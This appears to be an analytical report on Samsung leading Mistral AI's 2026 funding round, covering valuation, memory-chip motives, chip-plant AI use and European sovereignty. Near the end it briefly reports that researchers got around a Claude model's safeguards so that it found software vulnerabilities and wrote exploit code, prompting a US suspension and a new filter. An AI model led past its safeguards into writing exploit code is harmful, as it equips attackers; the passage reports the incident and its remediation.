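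Large 4 isn't especially cheap either. When the preview came out, LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the cost of running it the model's biggest weakness. Mistral has since roughly halved that cost, from $4.21 to $2.06 per task on the Intelligence Index. But Artificial Analysis found in October that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, more than twice Large 4's score, at $1.27 per task. These are prices for using the models over the internet. The cost on a customer's own servers depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

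None of the investors could have seen these results when they agreed the price, because the preview of Large 4 came out four weeks after the round. Mistral's flagship in September was Medium 3.5, which scores 5 on the current index. The investors may have seen early results in private, since Mensch was telling CNBC at the time that Mistral's next models would be "very competitive". Large 4 is much better than Medium 3.5, which somewhat supports the buyers' case, but it did not catch up with the leaders.

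### Whether Mistral is leaving frontier research

Some observers think Mistral has fallen too far behind to continue frontier research, which means trying to build the most capable models, or that it is turning into a company that rents out processors. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* asks whether Mistral has already lost or found a better position, and says it has clearly been outpaced in the race to build language models. On the French programming site Developpez, *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* blames the lost ground on a lack of computing power and funding, but acknowledges that Mistral's sales are growing.

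These doubts grew in August. The French Tech Journal describes a "general freakout" after Mistral announced that its new computing capacity would be mainly for inference (running finished models for customers) rather than for training new models. The same announcement included the plan to host GLM-5.2. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) described this as a move from only making models to also supplying infrastructure. It gave the example of a customer who uses Mistral's models for general tasks and the Chinese model for complex coding, which suggests that Mistral's own models are weaker at complex coding.

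Some of Mistral's supporters see it similarly. Olivier Sichel, who runs Caisse des Dépôts, praised the August plan for creating a "European neocloud". A neocloud mainly rents out AI processors. Investors usually pay less for a euro of a neocloud's revenue than for a euro of software revenue, because a neocloud has to buy more processors and electricity to grow, while a software company can sell another licence at little extra cost.

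Mensch rejected the criticism in a Financial Times interview quoted by The French Tech Journal: "We have built Mistral to train models and to scale them." He said the new money would give Mistral an amount of computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". The comparison is sensible because the Chinese companies have come much closer to the American leaders than Mistral has, on smaller budgets. Mensch defended hosting GLM-5.2 as a way to give customers a choice while protecting their data.

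Large 4 is the best evidence that Mistral has not given up on developing its own models. The company trained it from scratch, which it would have no reason to do if it only wanted to rent out processors. Mistral says that three further weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback, raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, "with no signs of saturation". If that is right, more computing power should improve the model further. Maier replies that this is only a forecast.

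Mistral still trains large models, but they are well behind the frontier, and a growing part of its business serves other purposes. It has also continued to rely on Z.ai. Its technical documentation page *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) directs customers to the newer GLM-5.3 as a replacement. Mistral's next large model will be a better test of Mensch's claim, because the company will have had time to spend some of the €3 billion on it.

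### The price compared with revenue

Investors often compare young companies by their revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by annual revenue. A high multiple means that buyers expect fast growth, high profits or both. Mistral's valuation of about $24.4 billion is roughly 24 times the $1 billion of annual recurring revenue it expects by the end of 2026, but about 61 times the $400 million that Sacra estimated for January.

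The lower multiple depends on Mistral meeting its forecast, and the higher one leaves out growth since January, so neither quite describes what the investors paid. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $400 million at the end of January to $1 billion at the end of December, it would have been about $730 million in early September, which gives a multiple of 33. That is only an interpolation between an outside estimate and a company forecast, but Mistral does not seem to have published a more recent revenue figure.

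OpenAI and Anthropic looked cheaper by the same measure. Landauro and Howcroft gave their valuations in September as $852 billion and $965 billion, or about $1.8 trillion together. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Their combined valuation was therefore about 18 times their revenue, and the multiple would be lower with September's revenue.

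Buyers of Mistral's shares paid more per dollar of revenue than buyers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, even though Mistral has weaker models and slower growth. Asplund put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion as of 2025 and Anthropic's at $14 billion in February 2026. On these figures and Todd's, their combined revenue nearly tripled in roughly half a year. Mistral's forecast implies that its revenue will grow two and a half times in eleven months.

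Mistral was already the most expensive on this measure at the start of the year. Asplund calculated multiples of 34 for Mistral, 29 for the Canadian developer Cohere, 27 for Anthropic and 25 for OpenAI. Like Mistral, Cohere sells AI to businesses that want control over their data, so investors may be paying extra for any company in that market. A small company can also multiply its revenue by ten more easily than one that already earns tens of billions of dollars, which could justify some of the difference.

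Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The French Tech Journal wrote in September that the sale could value the company at as much as $2 trillion. Together with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that would raise the two companies' combined multiple to about 29, based on July's revenue. Anthropic's revenue has probably grown a good deal since July, so the actual multiple would be lower.

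### The growth the price requires

A revenue multiple leaves out profit, which is what shareholders eventually need. If investors in 2031 are willing to pay 25 times Mistral's annual profit, a fairly generous price for an established company, Mistral would need a profit of about $1 billion a year to be worth the same $24.4 billion. But few people would take this much risk for no gain. If the September investors want 20% a year, the company has to be worth about $61 billion after five years, which at the same multiple requires a profit of about $2.4 billion a year.

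The revenue needed for this depends on the profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. The table assumes that Mistral meets its $1 billion revenue target at the end of 2026 and shows the average annual growth it would need over the next five years.

| Profit margin in 2031 | Revenue for the price to hold | Growth per year | Revenue for a 20% annual return | Growth per year |
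|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.3bn | 27% | $8.1bn | 52% |
| 20% | $4.9bn | 37% | $12.1bn | 65% |
| 10% | $9.8bn | 58% | $24.3bn | 89% |

With a software company's margin of 20% or 30%, the €20 billion price could hold even if Mistral's growth slowed sharply from its current rate. But to earn investors a good return at a 20% margin, Mistral would have to increase its revenue twelvefold in five years, or about 65% a year, while American and Chinese competitors offered better models throughout. If it ended 2026 with revenue of $700 million instead of $1 billion, it would have to grow 77% a year.

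The table also leaves out new shares. If Mistral sold a further 20% stake in new shares to pay for data centres, the company would have to be worth 25% more for the September investors to do equally well.

€21 billion was therefore a high price for Mistral's business in September, but not an absurd one for a company growing so fast. The valuation depends more on the future profit margin than on whether revenue reaches $1 billion a few months early or late. Renting out processors would help Mistral meet its revenue target, but if it cut the margin from 20% to 10%, the company would need twice as much revenue to be worth the same.

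## Did Samsung invest to sell memory chips?

Samsung makes memory chips, which every AI data centre needs, so as a strategic investor it may hope to gain sales as well as a return on its shares. 박 describes the investment partly as a way to secure AI companies as future chip customers. Forkast calls it a "dual-purpose play", in which Samsung supplies the memory for Mistral's computing clusters and also uses Mistral's models. On this view, Mistral will need a lot of memory as it builds data centres, and a supplier that owns part of the company is more likely to get the orders.

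Other accounts explain why Mistral would want Samsung as a shareholder, but not why Samsung would want to invest. 张, summarising the Financial Times report, wrote that the chip shortage was pushing AI developers to seek closer ties with suppliers. The German article *Scale-up-Finanzierung* (2026) suggested that Samsung could make it easier for Mistral to get high-performance memory.

### The memory shortage of 2026

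Memory makers could not keep up with demand from AI data centres in 2026, and customers began to reserve supplies years ahead. By the end of July, Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). By late October it had ten such agreements. Samsung also said it had sold its entire 2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at its target prices and expected supply to stay tight through 2028 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed*).

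Less official reports make stronger claims. *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Samsung had five-year contracts for all its HBM and 70% of its general-purpose DRAM. A month later, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) reported that customers had reserved most of Samsung's memory capacity for the next three years.

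The shortage made Samsung's chip division very profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, the division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on sales of 147.1 trillion won, a margin of 72%. Samsung's phone business lost 600 billion won that quarter, partly because memory had become so expensive.

The memory shortage gave Mistral a strong reason to get close to a memory maker. But Samsung has already sold next year's HBM and its customers keep asking for more, so it has little need to pay €1 billion for another customer.

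### The April talks at Hwaseong

Mensch travelled to South Korea in April 2026 with President Macron's business delegation. On 2 April, Mensch and other Mistral executives visited Samsung's chip campus at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and met Young Hyun Jun, who runs the chip division. The next day, Mensch spoke with Samsung's chairman at a state lunch.

The Investor, a Korean business news site, reported that Mistral was in talks with Samsung to secure advanced memory chips. It linked the visit to Mistral's new data centre near Paris, which was to have about 14,000 Nvidia processors. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* was more cautious, describing a discussion of "potential cooperation".

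Both articles rely on unnamed "industry sources" who spoke on the same Sunday. Both also quote an industry official who compared Mistral's visit with a recent one by Lisa Su, chief executive of the processor maker AMD. The two quotations are so alike that they probably come from the same person, so the articles count as one report. Photographs confirm the lunch, but Samsung's September announcement does not mention the meeting at Hwaseong or any talks about memory.

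The meeting is still good evidence that the relationship began with the chip division. 장 (2026) writes in *ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상* that the same division led the September investment. But the division also makes products other than memory and wanted AI for its own factories, so its involvement doesn't show that Samsung invested to sell memory.

### Samsung, Micron and the American laboratories

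Samsung had already formed ties with two much larger AI developers. In October 2025, it signed a letter of intent, a non-binding statement of plans, with OpenAI. Samsung (2025) said it would be a "strategic memory partner" for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and that OpenAI's demand could reach 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into hundreds of chips. OpenAI (2025) gave the same number, but as a production target for Samsung and its Korean rival SK hynix together. Neither Samsung nor OpenAI said that Samsung was buying shares in OpenAI.

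Samsung bought shares in Anthropic in May 2026, as part of a $65 billion funding round. Anthropic (2026) named Samsung, SK hynix and the American memory maker Micron as "strategic infrastructure partners" in the round. It said these relationships would help it expand its computing capacity reliably, but it did not announce a supply contract with any of them. Samsung invested several trillion won, the most of the three, according to unnamed industry sources in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Invest Trillions of Won in Anthropic* (2026). That is more than the roughly 1.6 trillion won Samsung would have invested in Mistral at the top of the range reported in July.

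On 22 June, Micron (2026) announced an agreement to supply Anthropic with memory and storage, and disclosed its investment in the company in the same press release. Micron was also using Anthropic's Claude models in its engineering and manufacturing. Reuters' *Micron, Anthropic sign AI infrastructure supply agreement* (2026) explained that AI developers were racing to secure parts and memory makers wanted to benefit from the demand. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* notes that the companies did not disclose the size of the supply agreement or the investment.

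| Chipmaker and AI developer | Shares | Memory supply |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and OpenAI, October 2025 | None announced | Letter of intent |
| Samsung and Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | No contract announced with the investment |
| Micron and Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Supply agreement |
| Samsung and Mistral, September 2026 | Yes, as lead investor | No contract announced with the investment |

Memory makers clearly saw a benefit in owning shares in AI developers, and Micron's deal is close to what we would expect between Samsung and Mistral if Samsung wanted to sell memory chips. But Samsung became OpenAI's memory partner without announcing any purchase of shares, so a stake isn't necessary for that kind of relationship. The ten customers with long-term supply agreements also suggest this, unless Samsung bought shares in most of them too.

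### Who buys the memory in an AI data centre

Mistral's data centres will need HBM and Samsung makes it, as many articles about the deal point out, but Mistral doesn't buy the HBM. A memory maker sells the stacked chips to the company that designs the processor, such as Nvidia. The stacks and the processor then go into a single package, which ends up in a server. By the time a customer like Mistral orders the server, the processor maker has already chosen whose memory is inside.

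In March 2026, for example, Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding with AMD on supplying HBM4, the latest generation of HBM, for AMD's MI455X processors (AMD, 2026). According to *Samsung's NVIDIA partnership deepens with next-gen NAND shipments* (Farooqui, 2026), Samsung also sells Nvidia HBM, ordinary DRAM and chip-manufacturing services.

If Mistral orders another thousand Nvidia processors, Nvidia orders the HBM for them from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Samsung may well supply some of it, but it would have supplied the same amount without owning part of Mistral. While HBM is scarce, Mistral's order may not increase total HBM sales, because Nvidia can only sell as many processors as it has memory for, and another customer would buy them if Mistral didn't.

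Mistral does have some purchases of its own to make:

| Item | Who usually chooses the supplier | Could Mistral choose Samsung? |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in an Nvidia processor | Nvidia | No |
| DRAM for servers | Server maker or data-centre owner | Often |
| Solid-state drives for storage | Server maker or data-centre owner | Often |
| HBM for a custom chip | The chip's designer and its partners | Only if Mistral designs a chip |
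| Manufacturing of a custom chip | The chip's designer and its partners | Only if Mistral designs a chip |

Mistral could agree to buy server DRAM and solid-state drives from Samsung for several years, much as Anthropic has agreed with Micron. The drives would store training data and finished models. How much Mistral could buy from Samsung depends on how it builds its data centres, because a customer that orders complete systems leaves more of the choice of parts to the system's maker. Farooqui reports that Samsung is sending more flash storage chips to Nvidia for one of Nvidia's storage systems, so some data-centre storage now comes through Nvidia too.

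A custom chip would change the relationship much more, because Mistral would have a say in whose HBM to use and would need a company to manufacture the processor. Samsung sells both HBM and chip manufacturing, and The Investor's sources said in April that cooperation could extend to Samsung's foundry business. Korean coverage of the Anthropic investment raised the same hope, including Daum's *Samsung, SK hynix invest in Anthropic as AI chip demand surges*.

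Mistral has no such chip yet. In May, Mensch told CNBC that the company was "not ruling it out", which NDTV presented as a plan in its headline, *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA, Plans To Design Its Own Computer Chips*. In Digital Today's slightly stronger account of the interview, Mensch said that the time would come for Mistral to make its own chips, but that it relied on Nvidia for now. A new processor usually takes years to design and bring into production.

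Samsung's experience with OpenAI also suggests that a partnership doesn't guarantee manufacturing orders. When OpenAI unveiled its first custom chip in June 2026, eight months after the letter of intent, it said Samsung's Taiwanese competitor TSMC would make the chip (Yang, *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*). Samsung might have a better chance of winning orders as a shareholder than as a partner, but a chip designer still has a strong reason to pick whichever factory makes the best chips.

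### No supply contract so far

Samsung's September announcement does not include an order for memory. It mentions memory as a product Samsung wants to improve with AI and refers generally to customers' needs, but does not describe Mistral as a customer. 장 noted that day that nobody had confirmed a specific memory contract, although Mistral could become a customer for HBM, server DRAM and solid-state drives. Neither company appears to have announced such a contract since.

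The omission matters because Samsung publicised its memory plans with OpenAI when it had only a letter of intent. If it had reached a similar understanding with Mistral, the signing at the Élysée would have been an obvious time to mention it. Micron, by comparison, devoted a section of its press release to its supply agreement with Anthropic.

However, Samsung doesn't always reveal who buys its chips. When a manager at OpenAI Korea spoke in September about joint work on new chips, Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers. OpenAI then said it had "nothing new to announce" and that the remark referred to existing ties, including the letter of intent. Samsung and Mistral could therefore have an undisclosed supply agreement. But Mistral is unlikely to be one of the ten customers with long-term contracts, because Wang describes the first five as leading global data-centre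 customers and Mistral is still small by that standard.

The companies may also have agreed on something weaker than a contract, such as a promise to discuss supply later. A shareholder can usually get a meeting, and even informal priority for chips is valuable in a shortage. Mistral would benefit from that first, while Samsung would benefit later if Mistral became a large buyer and favored Samsung for its earlier help.

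### The circular-financing objection

If Samsung did want its investment to lead to sales, critics of circular financing would object that it was funding purchases of its own chips.

If a chip supplier invests €1 billion in a customer and the customer spends 30% of it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports €300 million in sales. At a 70% margin, close to that of Samsung's chip division, the chips cost €90 million to make, and the supplier reports €210 million in profit. It doesn't record the €1 billion as a cost because it received shares in return. Anyone who looked only at the sales figures would think that demand had grown by €300 million, but the supplier provided that money.

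Now suppose that demand for AI falls. The customer stops ordering and its shares lose 60% of their value, so the supplier loses €600 million on the shares. After subtracting the profit it made on the chips, it is €390 million worse off than if it had neither invested nor received the orders. The result depends heavily on how much of the money comes back:

| Share of the €1bn spent on the supplier's chips | Reported sales | Profit on the chips | Result after the shares fall 60% |
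|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €100m | €70m | −€530m |
| 30% | €300m | €210m | −€390m |
| 60% | €600m | €420m | −€180m |
| 100% | €1bn | €700m | +€100m |

Mistral probably belongs near the top of the table, because it buys its processors from Nvidia and will spend much of the rest of its money on buildings, electricity, research and salaries. A little of Samsung's money could return through Nvidia's memory purchases. If Mistral spent €500 million on Nvidia systems, a tenth of that went on memory, and Samsung supplied a third of the memory, Samsung would receive about €17 million.

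Nvidia, as both a shareholder in Mistral and the maker of its processors, fits the objection much better than Samsung does.

Samsung's defenders can also fairly reply that it could sell its chips without the investment. The table assumes that the investment created the orders. During a shortage, a supplier can sell the chips Mistral would have bought to someone else at about the same price, so the investment doesn't raise its reported sales. Samsung says the shortage will last until at least the end of 2028.

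But the reply also undermines the idea that Samsung invested to sell memory. If Samsung can sell all the memory it makes without buying shares in its customers, the stake brings no extra sales for now, so nothing would offset the €600 million loss in the example. Investing to sell memory only makes sense for the period after the shortage, when customers can choose between suppliers again.

Samsung's shares were flat or slightly down after its record second-quarter results because investors doubted that the high margins on AI memory would last, according to S&P Global (2026). A supplier with that worry might well want loyal customers, but long-term contracts that oblige customers to buy would protect Samsung better than a stake in an AI developer, and it already has some of those contracts. A stake is poor protection because a fall in demand that hurt memory sales would also reduce the value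 of the stake and the developer's ability to place orders.

### How much the investment matters to Samsung

Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 107.4 trillion won, so an investment of €1 billion, or about 1.6 trillion won, would have used

1.6 trillion won ÷ 107.4 trillion won = 1.5%

of it, or less than a day and a half of profit. The dividend that Samsung approved for the same quarter, 30 trillion won, was about 19 times as large. Samsung has not disclosed what it actually invested, but even twice as much would have been easy to afford.

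Mistral's possible orders are also small relative to Samsung's chip sales. The company is spending €4 billion (about 6.3 trillion won) on data centres in France and Sweden. Even if all of it went to Samsung, including the money for land and buildings, it would equal about four days of the chip division's third-quarter sales. Mistral's plans for 2030 are much bigger, but it has yet to finance most of them.

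Samsung's main reason for investing is therefore unlikely to have been selling server memory and storage to Mistral. A chance to make Mistral's first processor and supply its HBM is a better reason, and the stake was cheap enough to justify even if that chance was fairly small. Samsung would have to wait years to learn whether it had won that work, but its chip division could start using Mistral's models immediately.

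## Did Samsung invest to use Mistral's models in its chip plants?

Samsung gives this as its reason for investing. Its chip division will use Mistral's software, including Mistral Large, to build customised on-premises models. Samsung wants to use these models to detect defects and tune equipment, and Han also mentions chip design.

Samsung will contribute its technical and manufacturing data, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026). The companies plan to introduce the models in stages, extend them to the memory, foundry and logic businesses, and eventually connect customers and partners. Samsung's announcement includes no timetable or numerical targets.

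박 reports that the chip division recently hired a computer vision specialist and a data engineering specialist. The hires suggest it is serious about using AI in its plants, though the specialists would be just as useful with another developer's models.

### What a better yield is worth

Yield is the percentage of chips on a wafer that work. A factory builds a chip layer by layer, and an advanced chip can take 1,000 steps or more. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips survive, but if each step ruins one in 1,000, only 37% do.

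The circuits are so small that tiny disturbances can ruin them. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, writes in the company's *Financial performance* that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree "may have huge implications" for work at this scale.

As an illustration, take an invented plant that processes 50,000 wafers a month, with 600 chips on each. If its yield rises from 70% to 72%, each wafer has 12 more working chips. At €10 a chip, that is worth

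50,000 wafers × 12 chips × €10 = €6 million a month,

or €72 million a year. Most of it is profit, because the plant has already paid to process the wafers. During a shortage, it can also sell every extra chip.

Engineers have a huge amount of data to help them find out why chips fail. Sensors record temperature, pressure and gas flow, microscopes photograph the wafers, and test equipment measures the finished chips. A single ASML machine produces about a terabyte of data a day, according to *ASML CEO*, an interview with chief executive Christophe Fouquet in the Dutch financial newspaper FD.

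Chipmakers already use statistics and image recognition on this data. If chips near the edge of the wafer start to fail, a statistical tool might trace the failures to one machine, and a vision model might identify the defects as dust particles. An engineer still has to work out where the dust came from, which can mean reading error logs, maintenance records and reports of similar faults. A language model can search that text quickly, suggest a cause and write code to check it against the sensor data. The suggested cause may be plausible but wrong, so someone has to test it before changing the machine.

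Language models are less obviously suited to finding the defects. *ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy*, by the chip analysts at TechInsights, argues that ASML's pattern-correction and inspection tools need vision-language models, which work with images as well as text. Samsung will probably need similar models to detect defects, whether from Mistral or elsewhere.

Samsung does want more AI in this area. *Samsung weighs in-house AI as foreign software fees surge* (Lee, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was considering replacing a core yield-analysis tool in its chip division with in-house AI, as the cost of foreign software rose. Mistral's models could be part of that, but Mistral is also a foreign supplier that charges for its software.

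### Why Samsung wants the models on its own servers

A chipmaker's process settings and yield figures would be valuable to its competitors. South Korean law also protects some of Samsung's knowledge of this kind as "national core technology". 박 writes that this makes it difficult to use the data with outside AI services, but does not say that the law forbids it. Running models on the company's own premises avoids much of the problem.

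*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Samsung's chip division found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, Samsung warned staff in a memo that outside services store data on external servers, where it is hard to delete and could reach other users (The Japan Times, 2023).

Samsung's chip division, where Jo places the leaks, heavily restricted tools like ChatGPT but did not ban them completely, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Many accounts say only that Samsung banned ChatGPT.

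By the time of the Mistral deal, Samsung had become much more relaxed about outside AI. Its device division allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June 2026, according to Nam (2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Ten days later, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that OpenAI was supplying ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding tool Codex to all of Samsung Electronics' staff in Korea, with manufacturing among the intended uses (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 삼성전자 업무에 챗GPT 등 AI 지원 본격화*; not the 박 cited above).

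"All staff in Korea" includes the chip division, so Samsung no longer objects to outside AI in general. The remaining reason to use on-premises models is to protect its most sensitive data, such as process settings and yields. That is still a good reason, because a model needs this data to improve yields.

### Whether Samsung needed Mistral

Samsung could have run other open-weight models on its own servers, including Chinese and American ones. OpenAI released two in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Some closed models can also run on a customer's own servers if the developer allows it, as Google does with Gemini. Samsung also has its own family of models, Gauss.

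| | Mistral Large 4 | Leading Chinese open-weight models | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 26 | 32 to 46 | About 60 |
| In-house use | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer offers it |
| Licence | Samsung can negotiate terms | Often allows commercial use and changes | Set by the developer |
| Help with customisation | Part of the partnership | Samsung would do more itself | Depends on the contract |
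| Origin | France | China | United States |

Model quality was clearly not Mistral's main advantage, especially as Samsung signed before Large 4 came out. General tests may poorly predict how well a model reads a chip plant's error logs after training on Samsung's data, but a stronger model is usually a better starting point.

The need for a licence wouldn't by itself explain an investment either, because Samsung could get free permission to run a model in its plants. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets companies modify a model and use it commercially.

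Using a Chinese model might worry Samsung's American customers, and Samsung competes with Chinese memory makers. The technical risk is smaller than it sounds, because a model on servers with no outside connection has no easy way to send data out, but Samsung may not want to explain that to every customer whose chips it makes.

Mistral's best advantage is probably its support. It regularly adapts models to clients' private data, and had already spent a year working with ASML, whose machines Samsung uses in its plants. Few other AI developers could offer both. Samsung could have hired engineers to adapt a free model, but they would have had to learn much of what Mistral already knew.

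### What ASML got from its partnership

The closest precedent for a Samsung investment is ASML's in September 2025. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. It invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and received a stake of about 11% and an advisory role.

According to Gulf Times, Fouquet and Mensch began by discussing how Mistral could help with scanner metrology, the measurements that reveal errors on the wafers. ASML's existing system could analyse only part of the data it collected. Fouquet told FD that ASML would never let its own or its customers' data leave the company, and that Mistral already made a business of adapting models on those terms. He expected all AI models to become similar in the long run, but they were still very different in late 2026.

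The first projects were modest. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists AI agents that look for software problems, analysis of machine logs to find the causes of faults, and automated technical documentation.

At ASML's shareholder meeting in April 2026, an investor asked what improvements to expect from the partnership. According to ASML's draft minutes (2026), Dassen replied that diagnostic tools had cut the time needed to analyse failures of the wafer stage, which holds and moves the wafer, from over ten hours to eight minutes.

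An article on ASML's website in June made a more modest claim. In early pilots with Mistral, ASML (2026) found certain errors more than 70% faster, with the same accuracy as its engineers. That would cut a ten-hour job to just under three hours. The two figures may describe different faults, and Dassen probably picked a good example. ASML did not report how many faults it tested in either case.

The same article describes work with Mistral on inspection and on optical proximity correction, which adjusts the pattern on the mask (the stencil for the circuit) so the chip comes out as intended. ASML completed an early test of its first generative AI tool with a customer in January 2026 but gave no figures.

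These results are encouraging for Samsung because its plants also lose production when a machine stops. But the results come from a company that owns part of Mistral, and they measure how quickly engineers find faults, not how many more chips work. Faster diagnosis improves yield only if the machine would otherwise have kept spoiling wafers.

Samsung does not appear to have published any measured results from its own deployment by early December, three months after the announcement. It may never publish the most useful results, such as yield figures, because they are among the data it is trying to protect.

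ASML has also become a customer for Mistral's future computing capacity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that ASML and four other organisations signed multi-year commitments, and that such commitments last around five years with no early exit. This suggests that ASML was satisfied with the partnership, but Stanciuc points out that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated customer. ASML benefits as a shareholder if Mistral grows.

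### Why buy shares instead of a licence?

Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that ASML did not need to invest in an AI company to use AI in its products, Gulf Times reports. Jefferies also noted that thousands of large companies use AI in product development without buying shares in the developers, according to FD. This objection applies equally to Samsung's investment. Jefferies thought ASML's real motive was to support a European AI company, but Fouquet denied this.

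Samsung's contracts support Menon's argument. The company gave its Korean staff ChatGPT without announcing any purchase of OpenAI shares. The extra working chips in the hypothetical plant would also be worth €72 million a year whether Samsung owned part of Mistral or only paid for its software.

Licensing the models would have required far less cash. Even at €50 million a year, several times what a typical large customer of Mistral could be paying, €1 billion would cover 20 years of fees. But this comparison somewhat overstates what Samsung would give up by investing, because it could later sell the shares. It would still risk Mistral losing value and forgo whatever else it could have earned with the money.

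Owning shares can give a customer influence over its supplier. Techzine's *Strategic partnership set to benefit ASML and Mistral AI* concludes that ASML wanted a degree of control and not just to be a customer. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, argues that ASML's governance position gives it faster access to Mistral's staff and intellectual property. Faster access matters because customising models takes skilled engineers, and Mistral doesn't have enough of them to give every client the same attention.

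The argument is weaker for Samsung than for ASML. Samsung's announcement does not mention a seat on the Strategic Committee or any other governance role. A lead investor may still get informal access, but Samsung could also have secured guaranteed engineering time through an ordinary contract.

Owning shares in a supplier also lets a customer profit from what it teaches that supplier. Mistral will learn from Samsung how to serve chipmakers and could use some of that experience to win other clients, even if Samsung's data stays private. But Samsung would gain little this way. An investment of €1 billion would have bought 4.8% of Mistral, so if the partnership added €500 million to Mistral's value, Samsung's shares would gain €24 million.

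Samsung may care more about whether Mistral survives. Once a plant depends on customised models, replacing them is slow and risky. If Mistral failed, Samsung could keep running the models on its own servers, provided the licence allowed it, but Mistral would no longer fix or improve them. According to ASML, Fouquet told shareholders that its partnership with Mistral had a similar strategic purpose to its earlier one with Zeiss, the German lens maker. ASML has also invested in Zeiss, and cannot build its most advanced machines without Zeiss's optics.

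Samsung doesn't depend on Mistral in that way, and could switch to another model with some effort. It also didn't need to lead the round to keep Mistral in business, since 22 other investors were putting in money. The plan to use Mistral's models explains wanting a partnership much better than it explains wanting shares. Samsung's most plausible reason for wanting shares as well is that they might secure better support and a say in Mistral's plans, at a price Samsung could easily afford.

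## Does Samsung's money make Mistral more or less independent?

Mistral promises its customers independence from foreign AI suppliers, yet a South Korean company led its largest funding round. Some observers see a contradiction in this, while others think the deal makes Mistral less dependent on the United States. They often mean different things by "sovereign":

| Meaning | Question | How Mistral could lose it |
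|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns the company and decides its future? | A foreign group buys it |
| Law | Which governments can give it orders? | It moves its head office abroad |
| Hardware | Whose processors do its models run on? | The US restricts exports of Nvidia chips |
| Continuity | Can customers keep running the models if the supplier is cut off? | It stops letting customers install them |

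In the press release carried by StorageNewsletter, Mistral defines sovereignty differently, as control over data, models, computing power and production systems. It says data should stay inside the customer's organisation and computing power should be "private and predictable". The customer should also be able to control and adapt the models, and to control and audit the production systems.

This definition is about the customer's control, so it covers continuity and part of hardware but not who owns Mistral. By that standard, Samsung's investment changes nothing. But Mistral has also used the broader meaning. Its policy paper *European AI* says European startups "too often end up acquired by non-European companies", and Mensch warns of reliance on "foreign dominance". Critics can fairly hold the company to that language when it sells shares abroad.

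### The American order of June 2026

Mistral's supporters often point to a recent American decision. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

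Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, prompting the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models could do the same, but Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

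Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the US government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models because the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also said the department could reimpose them if circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

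Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, made the same argument to Landauro and Howcroft in September without naming Anthropic, saying that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that customers should protect their supply chains.

The June order supports Bergqvist's point, but the disruption was modest. The two models had been out for three days, so few customers can have built anything important on them, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. It is more worrying for Europeans that American organisations got Mythos back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of the month.

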